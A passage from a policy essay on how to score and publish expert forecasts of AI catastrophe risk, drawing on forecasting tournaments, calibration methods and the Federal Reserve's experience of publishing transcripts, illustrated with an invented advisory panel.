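| 30 | 3.4 to 1 | 78% |
| 73 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Suppose one adviser puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 5% and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence against the first adviser, since the chance of that is about 60% on her estimate and 90% on the other's. An epidemic in the eleventh year would then multiply the odds in her favour by five, more than outweighing the other's earlier advantage.

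Scoring cannot usefully test forecasts of extinction, because survival is weak evidence about whose forecast was better, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to update the register. If the median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the tournament both spread their risk evenly over the years to 2100, ten years of survival would multiply the odds favoring the superforecaster's estimate over the expert's by only 1.003. Surviving the whole century would multiply them by 1.03.

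A scheme can gather evidence faster by choosing events that have many separate chances to occur. If the two advisers are forecasting a serious accident at one type of laboratory, and the country has 50 of them with similar and independent risks, 73 laboratory-years pass in about 18 months. A country doesn't have 50 independent chances of an epidemic each year, so this works only for precursors to an epidemic, such as laboratory accidents.

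The scoring body can also run one check on the day it receives the advice. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the standard formula for how a steady yearly risk f adds up over T years:

total risk = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant risk of 1% a year comes to 63.4% over a century, not the 100% people get by adding the yearly figures or the 1% they get by averaging them. An adviser who says 5% a year should therefore say about 40% for the decade. If she says 10% for the decade and has no reason to expect the danger to fall, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and the minister she advises can tell this without waiting ten years.

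### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues also scored forecasts up to 25 years after people made them, which is unusual. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to borders.

On nuclear weapons, specialists beat non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a baseline that used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092). So expertise can improve forecasts even 25 years out, but only on some subjects, and a minister can't assume that AI will be one of them.

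The comparison with AI is loose, because the study deliberately used things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons, and its samples were tiny. The study also shows that a badly chosen scale can lose information about rare events. Participants could answer only in steps of 10 points and were told to round anything nearer to zero than to 10 down to zero, so 65% of all their judgments were zero. An AI risk adviser needs a scale that can distinguish 0.1% from 1%, because the second risk is ten times the first.

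### Alarms at 5%

A warning can be sensible even if the event probably won't happen. Suppose a vaccine stockpile costs £20 million and would prevent £2 billion of losses in an epidemic. The minister should buy it if the chance of an epidemic is above 1%, so Moreau, the biologist on the invented panel, would be right to warn her of a 5% chance.

Suppose Moreau gives twenty such warnings in her career, all at 5%, and one epidemic happens. Her probabilities are perfectly calibrated and her average Brier score is 0.0475, though anybody counting alarms would say she was wrong 19 times out of 20. If she had said 60% each time to make sure the minister listened, her score would be worse, at 0.35.

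Scoring only the stated probability, and not the decision to raise an alarm, therefore deals with this problem. Moreau has no reason to keep quiet about a 5% danger, and a strong reason not to exaggerate it. The minister decides how much a missed epidemic matters compared with a wasted stockpile, and that decision doesn't affect the adviser's score. Publicity may still change how readily advisers warn, because newspapers can count alarms whatever the scoring body does.

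Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate dangers that make their own field look important. Everyone overestimated the risk of nuclear proliferation, but specialists did so less than the others. The sample included so few specialists that this result is only mildly reassuring about AI experts, some of whom have built careers on the dangers of AI.

### When the minister listens

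A warning that prevents the event is much harder to score, because the advice changes the outcome. Rao, the panel's intelligence analyst, forecast a 65% chance that an attack would seriously disrupt a hospital. Suppose he is exactly right if the minister does nothing, that backup systems would cut the chance to 15%, and that she buys them whenever the forecast is above 25%.

If Rao tells her 65%, she buys the backups and the true chance falls to 15%, so he will probably get a bad score for good advice. If he allows for her reaction and says 15%, she doesn't buy them and the chance stays at 65%. No number he gives her can be right, because the true chance is 15% if he says anything above 25%, and 65% otherwise.

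The Brier score also stops rewarding honesty. Rao's expected score, where lower is better, is 0.38 if he says 65% and 0.14 if he says 26%, which is just enough to make her buy. The proof that he does best by stating his belief assumes that his forecast doesn't affect the event. Scoring his probability instead of the alarm doesn't fix this, because stating the probability also affects the event.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the think tank RAND, observes that predictions of rapid AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed it up. Its example is Moore's Law, the prediction that chips would keep improving at a steady rate, which the industry turned into a shared plan. An adviser who predicts an AI race and persuades a government to fund it might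 get an excellent score partly because the advice helped cause the race.

Scorers could try to judge what would have happened otherwise. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their nuclear forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the only alternative history of that kind they found reasonably plausible. This increased the specialists' lead, but the lead vanished when they rescored the forecasts as if there had been a nuclear war instead. A scoring body could publish a second score like this beside the real one, but it shouldn't replace the real one, because the second score depends on which alternatives the scorers find plausible.

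### Conditional forecasts

Rao can avoid this problem by giving two probabilities, 65% if the minister does not buy the backups and 15% if she does. Neither requires guessing whether she will buy them. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions like these for another reason, which is that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% forecast alone whether anything they do would change the probability.

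But the scoring body voids any forecast whose condition isn't met. If the minister buys the backups, the 65% forecast for going without them is never tested, even though it persuaded her to buy them. An adviser who wants more safeguards could therefore exaggerate the danger of not having them without hurting his score, as long as she always followed his advice.

The minister can sometimes test both numbers. If she can equip only 100 of 200 hospitals in the first year, she can choose them at random and ask Rao for a forecast for each half. A developer that strengthens its safeguards after a warning can keep a copy of the old version and let testers attack it in a closed laboratory. Neither method works for a danger that a country faces only once.

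The largest recent set of conditional forecasts about AI catastrophes covers the five years to 2030. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause in that period. The experts made one estimate for "business as usual", with no further measures against AI risks, and another for a world with pragmatic measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of being catastrophic under business as usual, and five a chance above 10% with the measures.

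These probabilities are high enough for a few years to matter. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be at most 15%. But they overlap a good deal. If an AI system helped somebody make a bioweapon, for example, the resulting disaster might count under two of the categories.

Scoring them will still be hard. Governments will probably take some of the measures and not others, so 2030 won't match either scenario. The scale also includes harms such as the collapse of democracy, which two honest scorers could easily judge differently. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. A scoring body that wanted to use the study would have to publish its definitions of the two scenarios now, before anyone knows which forecasts those definitions would favour.

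### Nearer steps

A catastrophe usually requires several steps, and some of them can be tested long before the whole sequence happens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts on this problem. It points out that nobody can confirm a model of catastrophes by waiting for the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. It suggests checking parts of the model, for example with randomised trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices complete a hacking task.

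Researchers could check part of Luca Righetti's estimate of the danger from lone attackers. Righetti assumes that AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of graduates to make a dangerous pathogen. A trial with safe substitutes could test whether the increase in graduates able to do comparable laboratory work is 2, 10 or 30 points. It couldn't test how many graduates want to kill people, so that number would remain a judgment. An error in it would change the final estimate as much as an equal percentage error in the 10-point figure.

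METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, if near-term tests of AI's ability to do AI research gave various hypothetical results.

Sarma and colleagues propose attaching decisions to these indicators as well. For example, they say governments should rethink their plans once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. This lets officials prepare without first settling who is right about the distant future. But a forecaster's score on benchmarks or task lengths only measures skill at predicting those things. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, precise questions about AI and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

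### Testing advisers on questions with known answers

Advisers can also be scored quickly on questions whose answers the scorer already knows. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of this kind, which is used to combine experts' estimates of technical risks. Each expert answers perhaps ten "seed" questions from her own field, such as how many days testers needed to break the safeguards of an unnamed model. For each question, she gives three numbers that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being too high.

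If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below her lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The scorer compares these expected shares p with the actual shares s over N questions:

distance = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

He then calculates her calibration score, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would be at least this far off through bad luck.

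Suppose Okafor, who tests models at the government's AI institute, has five true answers in each of his two middle ranges and none outside them. His distance is 2.1 and his calibration score is about 0.55. Lindqvist, who runs the evaluation firm, has three in each middle range, two below them and two above. Her distance is 6.2 and her score is about 0.10. The scorer multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody does well by giving very wide ranges. The product becomes the expert's weight, but anyone whose calibration score falls below a set level gets no weight.

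Weighting AI risk advisers by how well they answer seed questions has the great advantage of taking only an afternoon. It assumes that people who judge the seed questions well will also judge the real question well. That is reasonable if the real question is how long the next model's safeguards will last. For extinction, no seed question resembles the real one, and the tournament results suggest that weights based on short-run accuracy would barely change the combined estimate.

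The method is more promising for correcting a shared bias. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that surveys experts on the state of American democracy, prints its experts' median forecasts beside a version corrected for pessimism. A ministry could do the same for its panel if years of records showed that the advisers overrated danger on questions whose outcomes are now known. It would have to be careful about applying the correction to catastrophes. The 2025 forecasters overestimated public concern about AI and underestimated how much AI would help with dangerous weapons, so a single correction for pessimism would have made some of their forecasts worse.

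### Predicting what others will answer

Reciprocal scoring also avoids the wait, by rewarding forecasters for how well they predict one another's forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for the distant questions. If Moreau expects the other forecasters to think hard and get close to the truth, her best prediction of their answers is her own best estimate of the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method did as well as ordinary scoring in tests such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

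They doubt that scoring forecasters on how well they guess each other's answers works for AI extinction. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which isn't clear when there is so little evidence to study. It also assumes that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. Since the tournament published its medians, a forecaster can start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust slightly, so the forecasts might converge without anybody having learned anything. This would happen even sooner on a panel of five advisers who read each other's articles.

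The expert panel's first report shows how easily such answers can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was closest to reality. The report described the average expert as giving the rapid scenario a 23% chance, although the question had asked for a share of the panel.

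Readers noticed two errors in this. The scenario closest to reality may still describe it inaccurately. More seriously, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is sure that the result will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will vote for "rapid". Another thinks there is a 30% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone votes for "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average vote share of 30%, but the first thinks there is no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second thinks there is a 30% chance.

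The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. An official who read only the first version would have seen a probability that nobody had given. Anyone who uses this kind of question in private advice should also ask how likely the scenario is, and record the two answers separately.

### Should a government use extinction probabilities at all?

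Narayanan and Kapoor think it shouldn't. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, from a reliable theory, or from personal judgment. Insurers, for example, use past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and can work out the effects of a large one. Extinction by AI has no past cases or reliable theory to draw on, so forecasters have only their judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

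They also argue that a good record can't make up for the missing justification. If someone with a brilliant record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing. Scoring rules are also poor at catching people who exaggerate rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first got the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

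That calculation is much less discouraging if both forecasters answer the same questions, because neither can then be luckier in the questions they get. Under the same assumptions, the Brier score would need about 80,000 questions to tell them apart. About 800 would be enough if the scoring body asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, the only ones on which the two forecasters differ. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

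So a government could find out whether an adviser habitually exaggerates rare dangers if it were willing to ask her hundreds of questions about them, but it still wouldn't know whether she exaggerates this one. The argument about aliens is the better one, and a larger sample doesn't answer it.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that very unsure forecasters have a reason to give numbers from the top of their range, because the logarithmic score heavily penalises a low probability when the event happens. Suppose an adviser thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by saying 0.5%, the average of the two. They suggest that a middle value might better reflect what she believes. But a minister weighing costs needs the average, because there is an even chance that the risk is 1%. The 0.5% isn't inflated, but the minister ought to know how wide the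 adviser's range is.

Their essay came out before the tournament's first questions resolved, and one of its judgments now looks weaker. They thought that if officials must use such numbers, the superforecasters' were preferable to the AI experts'. The superforecasters have done clearly worse than the experts on the AI results so far, though that doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

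Their main objection is political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one. They also suspect that these forecasters lean towards alarm, because worry about AI is part of what draws people to AI safety and forecasting. They don't object to companies using such forecasts privately, or to governments using forecasts of nearer milestones.

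Narayanan and Kapoor go on to say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, but one reader of the essay replied that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AI disasters as defence planners treat an attack on Taiwan. Planners prepare for it because it is plausible and would be terrible, without waiting for agreement on its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor come fairly close to this approach when they favour policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates.

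They go too far in wanting to drop the numbers and go back to plain words. Plain words can hide a huge disagreement, as "serious possibility" did in 1951. An adviser who puts the risk of AI extinction at one in ten thousand and another who puts it at one in ten could both honestly call it a risk worth taking seriously, and the minister would think they agreed. The register should record both numbers, with the advisers' reasons, and mark them as forecasts that nobody can score.

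## Who should see the scores, and when

A score helps only the people who see it, and every extra reader adds some risk. The scoring body can show the scores to the adviser alone, to the client as well, or to an oversight committee. If it makes them public, it can publish an average for the whole panel, delay publication for some years, or publish each adviser's score by name immediately.

### From one reader to everybody

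If only the adviser sees her scores, she gets feedback that most experts lack and has no audience to impress. Almost nothing leaks, though a score can reveal a secret outcome. If she gave a classified event a 90% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.81, she knows the event didn't happen. But she can ignore a bad score, and the client will go on trusting her as before.

A client who also sees the scores can use them to decide which advisers to believe. But he may use them selectively, citing a poor average to drop an adviser he already disliked, or a good one to defend a decision he had already made. He has read the forecasts, so he learns little confidential information from the scores unless the adviser has other clients. For example, Lindqvist, who runs the evaluation firm on the invented panel, also advises developers. An average over all her work would give the minister some information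 about how her private forecasts for those companies turned out.

A parliamentary committee with security clearance could ask why a minister still relies on somebody whose forecasts keep failing. As a precedent, ODNI already sends Congress the findings of its reviews of intelligence reports. But committees are partisan, and opposition members would presumably look for the misses. The committee also needs to read the questions, or it can't tell whether an adviser earned her score on easy ones. The wording of a question can reveal as much as the answer. Anyone who read "Will intruders copy the weights of this developer's unreleased model from its Nevada site by March?" could infer that somebody thinks the site is weak, whatever probability the adviser gave.

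Publishing one average for the whole panel lets citizens see whether the minister's advisers beat a simple baseline, without revealing any adviser's own score. But the average can conceal one bad adviser among four good ones, and frequent updates can reveal the scores of single forecasts. Suppose the panel's average is 0.1900 over 40 forecasts, and a month later it is 0.1957 over 41. Anyone can multiply out the totals and find that the new forecast scored about 0.42, which means an adviser gave about 65% to something that didn't happen, or 35% to something that did. The scoring body can prevent this calculation by rounding to two decimal places and publishing once a year.

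A delay of several years makes most secrets less sensitive and gives the scoring body time to collect enough forecasts to separate skill from luck. But it also means that a poor record comes out after the minister has acted on the advice and perhaps left office. This problem is worse in AI than in most subjects because the field changes so quickly. In December 2026, a body with a five-year delay would be releasing forecasts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A delay also doesn't make every secret safe to publish, because a question that describes a plausible route to a dangerous pathogen is just as dangerous five years later.

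Publishing advisers' names with their scores as soon as a forecast comes due gives the public and other clients the most useful information while they can still use it. It also puts the most pressure on advisers to protect themselves and reveals the most about their private advice. If Okafor is known to test models for the government's AI institute, and his average score gets much worse in the month when a developer's safeguards fail, the developer's rivals can guess what he told the minister.

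### An accident at the Federal Reserve

The best natural experiment on publishing private expert advice comes from the US central bank. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, consists of seven governors in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members thought that the tapes were the only verbatim record and that staff later erased them. In October 1993, under pressure from a congressman, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, five years after each meeting. Greenspan had told Congress that he feared publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

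The members hadn't chosen the change and most didn't see it coming, so a researcher can compare how they talked before and after. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) does this for the four years on either side. Because the economy also changed in those years, the paper compares newcomers with veterans in the same meetings. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so they should have reacted more if members were reacting to future readers.

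Hansen and his colleagues used a program that groups words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, then calculates how much of each statement belongs to each topic. They also counted words, numbers, questions and separate statements. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, mostly from notes prepared over several weeks. In the second, members responded to a policy Greenspan proposed, so they had to improvise more. The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before publication.

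| What the newcomer did | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −1% to −7% | Up about 5% on one measure of three |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting from Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the first part, newcomers seem to have prepared better, because they cited more data and raised subjects their colleagues hadn't. In the second they conformed more. They withdrew from the argument, read out longer statements and disagreed less. These two effects work against each other.

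To judge whether preparation or conformity mattered more, Hansen and his colleagues adapted Google's original method for ranking web pages, which counts a page as important if important pages link to it. They count a member as influential if the topics he raises turn up later in the remarks of other influential members. After publication began, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence from one meeting to the next rose by 1% to 5% on the whole committee and by 2% to 12% on Greenspan, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

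Hansen and his colleagues repeated the calculations with an invented change in October 1990 and found almost no effect, so the newcomers weren't already drifting that way. But a member can influence which topics his colleagues discuss without being accurate. If he expects historians to read his remarks, he can add figures without understanding the economy any better, and his colleagues may take up a topic because he raised it well or because it was in the news. Hansen and his colleagues accept that their result doesn't prove monetary policy improved.

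The evidence for conformity also has weak points. The 3.5% figure is a prediction from the topics members discussed, based on an earlier hand-coded record of who disagreed aloud. When Hansen and his colleagues used that record directly, the effect pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. The effect also lost significance when they sorted the words into 70 topics. Meade, who compiled the hand-coded record, later lowered her published rates of voiced disagreement in a correction to *The FOMC* (2005), but she kept her conclusions.

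### What happened to the arguments

Other researchers are less positive about the 1993 change. In a separate analysis of the transcripts, they counted the words people use when they give reasons, such as those that introduce a premise or a conclusion, and found that publication had no direct effect on how much members reasoned. Members reasoned more when they disagreed more often and when they shared the speaking time more equally. Publication could therefore reduce reasoning indirectly if it discourages disagreement, but the researchers found no clear effect on disagreement either.

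*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study of whether publication makes members more reluctant to disagree, and it found that members challenged the chairman's proposals less often afterwards. Formal votes changed more. *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) compiles the committee's dissenting votes back to 1936, and *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) gives the totals for governors and regional presidents.

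| Period | Dissents by governors | Dissents by regional presidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1993 | 204 | 169 |
| 1994–2013 | 4 | 72 |

Governors went from more than five dissents a year to one every five years, while the presidents' rate fell much less. Calomiris and Mamaysky think that governors now negotiate their disagreements outside the meeting, where nobody takes notes. That would be easy for them because they work in the same buildings as the chairman.

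Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, use a model to explain why this could happen. Three experts who care about their reputations must make a decision. Competent experts usually agree, so outsiders take open disagreement as a sign that somebody is incompetent. If the experts have to publish their discussion, they first settle their differences in an unrecorded meeting, then show only agreement in public. If one of the three misses the private meeting, the other two may decide without hearing what she knows, which can make decisions worse than they would be under full secrecy. Swank and his colleagues find the Fed's votes and members' recollections broadly consistent with the model.

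Hansen and his colleagues have a partial answer. The committee's rules discourage the whole group from meeting informally, and the researchers' results got stronger when they left out the governors, who had the easiest access to the chairman. The governors may still have settled things privately, but the regional presidents, who are scattered around the country, are the least able to do so.

Publication probably doesn't fully explain why the dissents vanished. The votes were already public before 1993, and the transcripts added only the discussion. Greenspan was also unusually dominant. Dissent has since returned, although the committee still publishes transcripts after a delay of years. In April 2026, four members dissented, the most since October 1992, and one of them was a governor (Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026)). All three rate cuts in 2025 also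 drew dissents, according to Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?*. Votes also understate disagreement. University of Texas' *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) describes research in which members' views differ widely, while the final decision stays close to what the chair wanted.

The newest study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), tries to measure what matters most, whether members gave the right advice. It uses a statistical model of the committee from 1970 to 2008 to estimate each member's policy leanings, competence and concern for reputation, and then to calculate how they would have voted under secrecy and under publication. Members dissented less on average under publication but were more often right. They did better in recessions and worse in booms. The main reason seems to be that members who leaned towards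 high or low interest rates suppressed that bias to look competent and neutral.

That is encouraging for AI risk advice, where advisers have strong leanings. But the members' accuracy is an estimate, because the model infers the right policy from their votes. It also assumes that some members are experts who always know the right policy. No one has checked the committee's recommendations against a sealed record of forecasts.

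The Fed published what members said, without scores, so its lessons for a scoring scheme are indirect. Scores would probably do more than transcripts to improve preparation, since a padded speech doesn't improve a Brier score. A score also penalizes members who conform when the group is wrong. The clearest lesson from the Fed is that advisers should be able to argue without a public record, and the scheme should publish only results based on the probabilities they settle on. The Bank of England chose a similar approach. Members of its rate-setting committee debate freely on the first day and read out prepared positions on the second, and in 2015 the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of the second day only, with an eight-year delay.

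### Bodies that publish their own record

Some public forecasters already publish evaluations of their own forecasts. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress independent forecasts of the budget and the economy, regularly reviews its past economic forecasts. Each review compares the office's two-year and five-year forecasts of economic growth, inflation, interest rates and other figures with what happened. It reports the average error, which shows whether the office tends to forecast too high or too low, and the typical size of the errors. It also gives the same measures for the White House and a group of private forecasters, and discusses the causes of the largest errors, such as recessions that almost no one predicted. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility also regularly publishes evaluations of its forecasts.

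A scheme for scoring AI risk advice could copy the CBO's comparison of its errors with those of other forecasters, because an error of two points means little until the reader knows how far off the others were. Other features of the CBO's review would be harder to copy. The office publishes its forecasts when it makes them, so the review reveals nothing confidential. Government statisticians produce most of the figures used to check the forecasts. The office also issues its forecasts as an institution, so a bad year isn't publicly tied to one economist.

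Even an institution may protect its reputation at the expense of accuracy. Fed staff prepare forecasts for the committee, and the Fed releases them years later. Calomiris and Mamaysky report a study showing that the text staff wrote to accompany those forecasts contained information that would have made the numbers more accurate. The Fed researchers they asked all said this was because the Fed avoids sudden changes, so as not to admit that it had missed something. A scoring rule penalises this habit only slightly.

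Publishing scores after the event also avoids a problem with publishing live forecasts. Milo (2026), in *Fed Communication and Market Attention*, studied more than 300,000 reports by professional forecasters. When the Fed communicates, forecasters give it more of their attention and move their forecasts towards its view. They get better at predicting the Fed's next moves and worse at predicting the economy. If a ministry published its panel's current forecasts about AI, outside researchers might start copying them, and the ministry would lose the independent forecasts it needs for comparison.

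The Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, cut its statement on interest rates from 341 words in April to 132 in June and removed hints about future moves (Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*). Robert Hetzel, a former official of the Richmond Fed, wants the Fed to release staff forecasts and transcripts sooner, for the sake of accountability (Koroes (2026), in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). These changes are compatible, because a body can say less about what it expects next and still show sooner how its earlier expectations turned out.

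### Blame after each failure

Keeping advice secret doesn't protect advisers from public judgment after a disaster. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), call the effect of such judgment on intelligence agencies "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies for missing the September 11 attacks, and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that weren't there. An agency blamed for missing a threat starts raising alarms on weaker evidence. When false alarms accumulate, critics blame it for those too, so it demands stronger evidence and becomes more likely to miss the next attack.

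The agency gets no better at telling real dangers from false ones in either phase. Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and judges each from a noisy measure of danger. The table assumes the noise follows a bell curve.

| Evaluator | Dangerous models caught, of 20 | Safe models wrongly flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| After blame for a miss | 17 | 40 |
| After blame for false alarms | 10 | 13 |
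| With tests twice as good at separating the two groups | 17 | 13 |

Moving between the first two rows reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The third row is better than the second for a minister who fears missed dangers and no worse for a developer who fears false alarms, so neither has a reason to object to it. Tetlock and Mellers argue that if both parties agree beforehand on how to measure accuracy, an agency can find out which training and methods bring it closer to the third row. They say they don't know how much room for improvement there is, and their curves are hypothetical.

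The cycle could start in AI. Officials who took heavy criticism for the June directive against Anthropic might wait for firmer evidence next time. If someone then used an AI model in a serious attack, critics would say the officials had waited too long. A record of what the officials expected, and how often such expectations come true, would give both groups of critics a better basis for judgment than the latest case.

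Tetlock and Mellers also explain why no agency wants to go first. An agency that publishes its errors may lose more credibility than it gains from candour. Its scores may look poor beside a prediction market's, and critics it invites to make competing forecasts will often beat it. They recommend starting the conversation in closed meetings, and most of the openness they ask for is towards Congress and the White House. So their argument supports giving an oversight committee access to the scores more directly than it supports publishing them. It also relies on politicians wanting an accurate agency, though Tetlock and Mellers recognise that some may prefer one they can use in office and attack in opposition.

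### Should the scores carry names?

Citizens bear the risk when advice about AI is bad. If Rao, the panel's intelligence analyst, is wrong about attacks on hospitals, operations are cancelled for patients who had no say in hiring him. The minister can replace a poor adviser, but she may not want to. The fate of the 1970s percentages and of the classified prediction market suggests that clients often don't care much about accuracy. The minister could receive a bad private score for Haddad, the former executive she likes to phone, and keep phoning him.

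Reputations in this field also rest largely on access. People listen to Haddad because he used to run part of an AI company and because the minister listens to him. A young researcher with no contacts may have better judgment but can't prove it. Evaluators have a further problem, since the developer who pays Lindqvist may value an easy relationship over a correct forecast. With a public record under her own name, she could risk annoying a customer, because other customers could see that she is usually right.

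These are good arguments, and I would expect them to be decisive if advisers had no way to respond to being scored, but they have several. The best can leave, since people with rare knowledge of AI have other offers and, unlike the tournament's volunteers, careers to protect. Those who remain can hedge. Moving a forecast from 90% to 80% barely worsens an adviser's expected score, and it spares her a headline about being 90% sure and wrong. Advisers can also move their real advice to phone calls and dinners that no auditor can check, as the Fed's governors seem to have moved their disagreements out of the meeting.

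Early scores published under advisers' names would also be a poor guide to who is better, because telling two good advisers apart can take hundreds of questions that both have answered. Newspapers would print the ranking after the first 20, and advisers would know that the public was holding them responsible for luck.

A delay answers this objection better than anonymity does. After five years at three forecasts a month, each adviser has made 180. If they all answered the same questions, that would be enough to detect a true difference of about 0.04 between two of them, so publishing names would begin to be informative. In the meantime, to deal with a minister who ignores bad scores, the scoring body could publish a yearly count of current advisers whose records are reliably worse than the baseline, without naming them. Journalists could then ask the minister why she still employs one. With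 a panel of five, they might guess who is being counted, so this works better if several ministries report together.

None of this would satisfy someone who thinks people who influence decisions this large should answer for them publicly at the time. A named score would be fairer for an adviser who already uses the role in public. If Haddad goes on television as the minister's expert on AI, viewers have a much stronger claim to know how his forecasts have done than to know how Okafor's have done, since Okafor never speaks to the press.

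### What the public would read about the panel

Suppose the scoring body publishes its first report on the five advisers early in 2028. The main page could be as short as this:

| Item | 2027 |
|---|---|
| Forecasts in the register | 180 |
| Settled, void and still open | 40, 3 and 137 |
| Times an adviser declined to give a number | 6 |
| Panel's average Brier score | 0.19 |
| Average score of the baseline forecasts | 0.21 |
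| Score for answering 50% every time | 0.25 |
| Events the panel called 90% likely | 8 of 10 happened |
| Advisers reliably worse than the baseline | Too early to tell |

A note underneath should warn readers that 40 forecasts are far too few to confirm the panel's 0.02 lead over the baseline. It should also list the forecasts by broad subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, but show scores for a subject only once it has at least 20 settled forecasts.

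The report would leave out the advisers' names, the questions, the probabilities and the decisions they informed. Readers wouldn't learn that Rao put the chance of a serious attack on a hospital at 65%, or that Lindqvist put the chance of a particular model being withdrawn at 5%. The report also wouldn't credit Moreau's 1% forecast of a biological weapons prosecution if nobody was prosecuted, because almost any adviser would have predicted that outcome.

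The scoring body would open each entry five years after the forecast is settled, publishing the name and the random string that lets anyone check the sealed fingerprint. The five years should run from settlement because a forecast for 2035 would otherwise be published before its outcome was known. A reviewer would hold back entries that are still dangerous, and the report would state how many and why. Rao's hospital forecast could probably be published in full, since the public would have known about the attacks for years. One of Moreau's might stay closed for decades if its wording describes how somebody could make a disease. Haddad's would open in the summer of 2032, showing his remark about AI doing half the research by summer next to the 40% he gave when the registrar asked him for a number.

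## Who could run the scheme, and under what rules

A scoring body would have to run the register, the seals and the yearly report. It must see the advice on the day advisers give it, including what they say by phone. It has to be independent of both the advisers it scores and the clients who rely on them, because either can benefit from a generous ruling. It also needs the power to publish embarrassing results and a way of settling disputes that the losing side will accept.

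### Who could score advice to governments

No existing public body meets all of these requirements. An intelligence ombuds, such as the ODNI official who hears analysts' complaints in confidence, already works with secret material. But she belongs to the office whose analysts she would score, and she can't publish. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of an American agency, is a stronger candidate. Federal law gives inspectors general a right to their agency's records, and they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. But the president can remove them, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Inspectors general also spend much of their time on fraud and misconduct, so an adviser could mistake a letter about her Brier score for an accusation.

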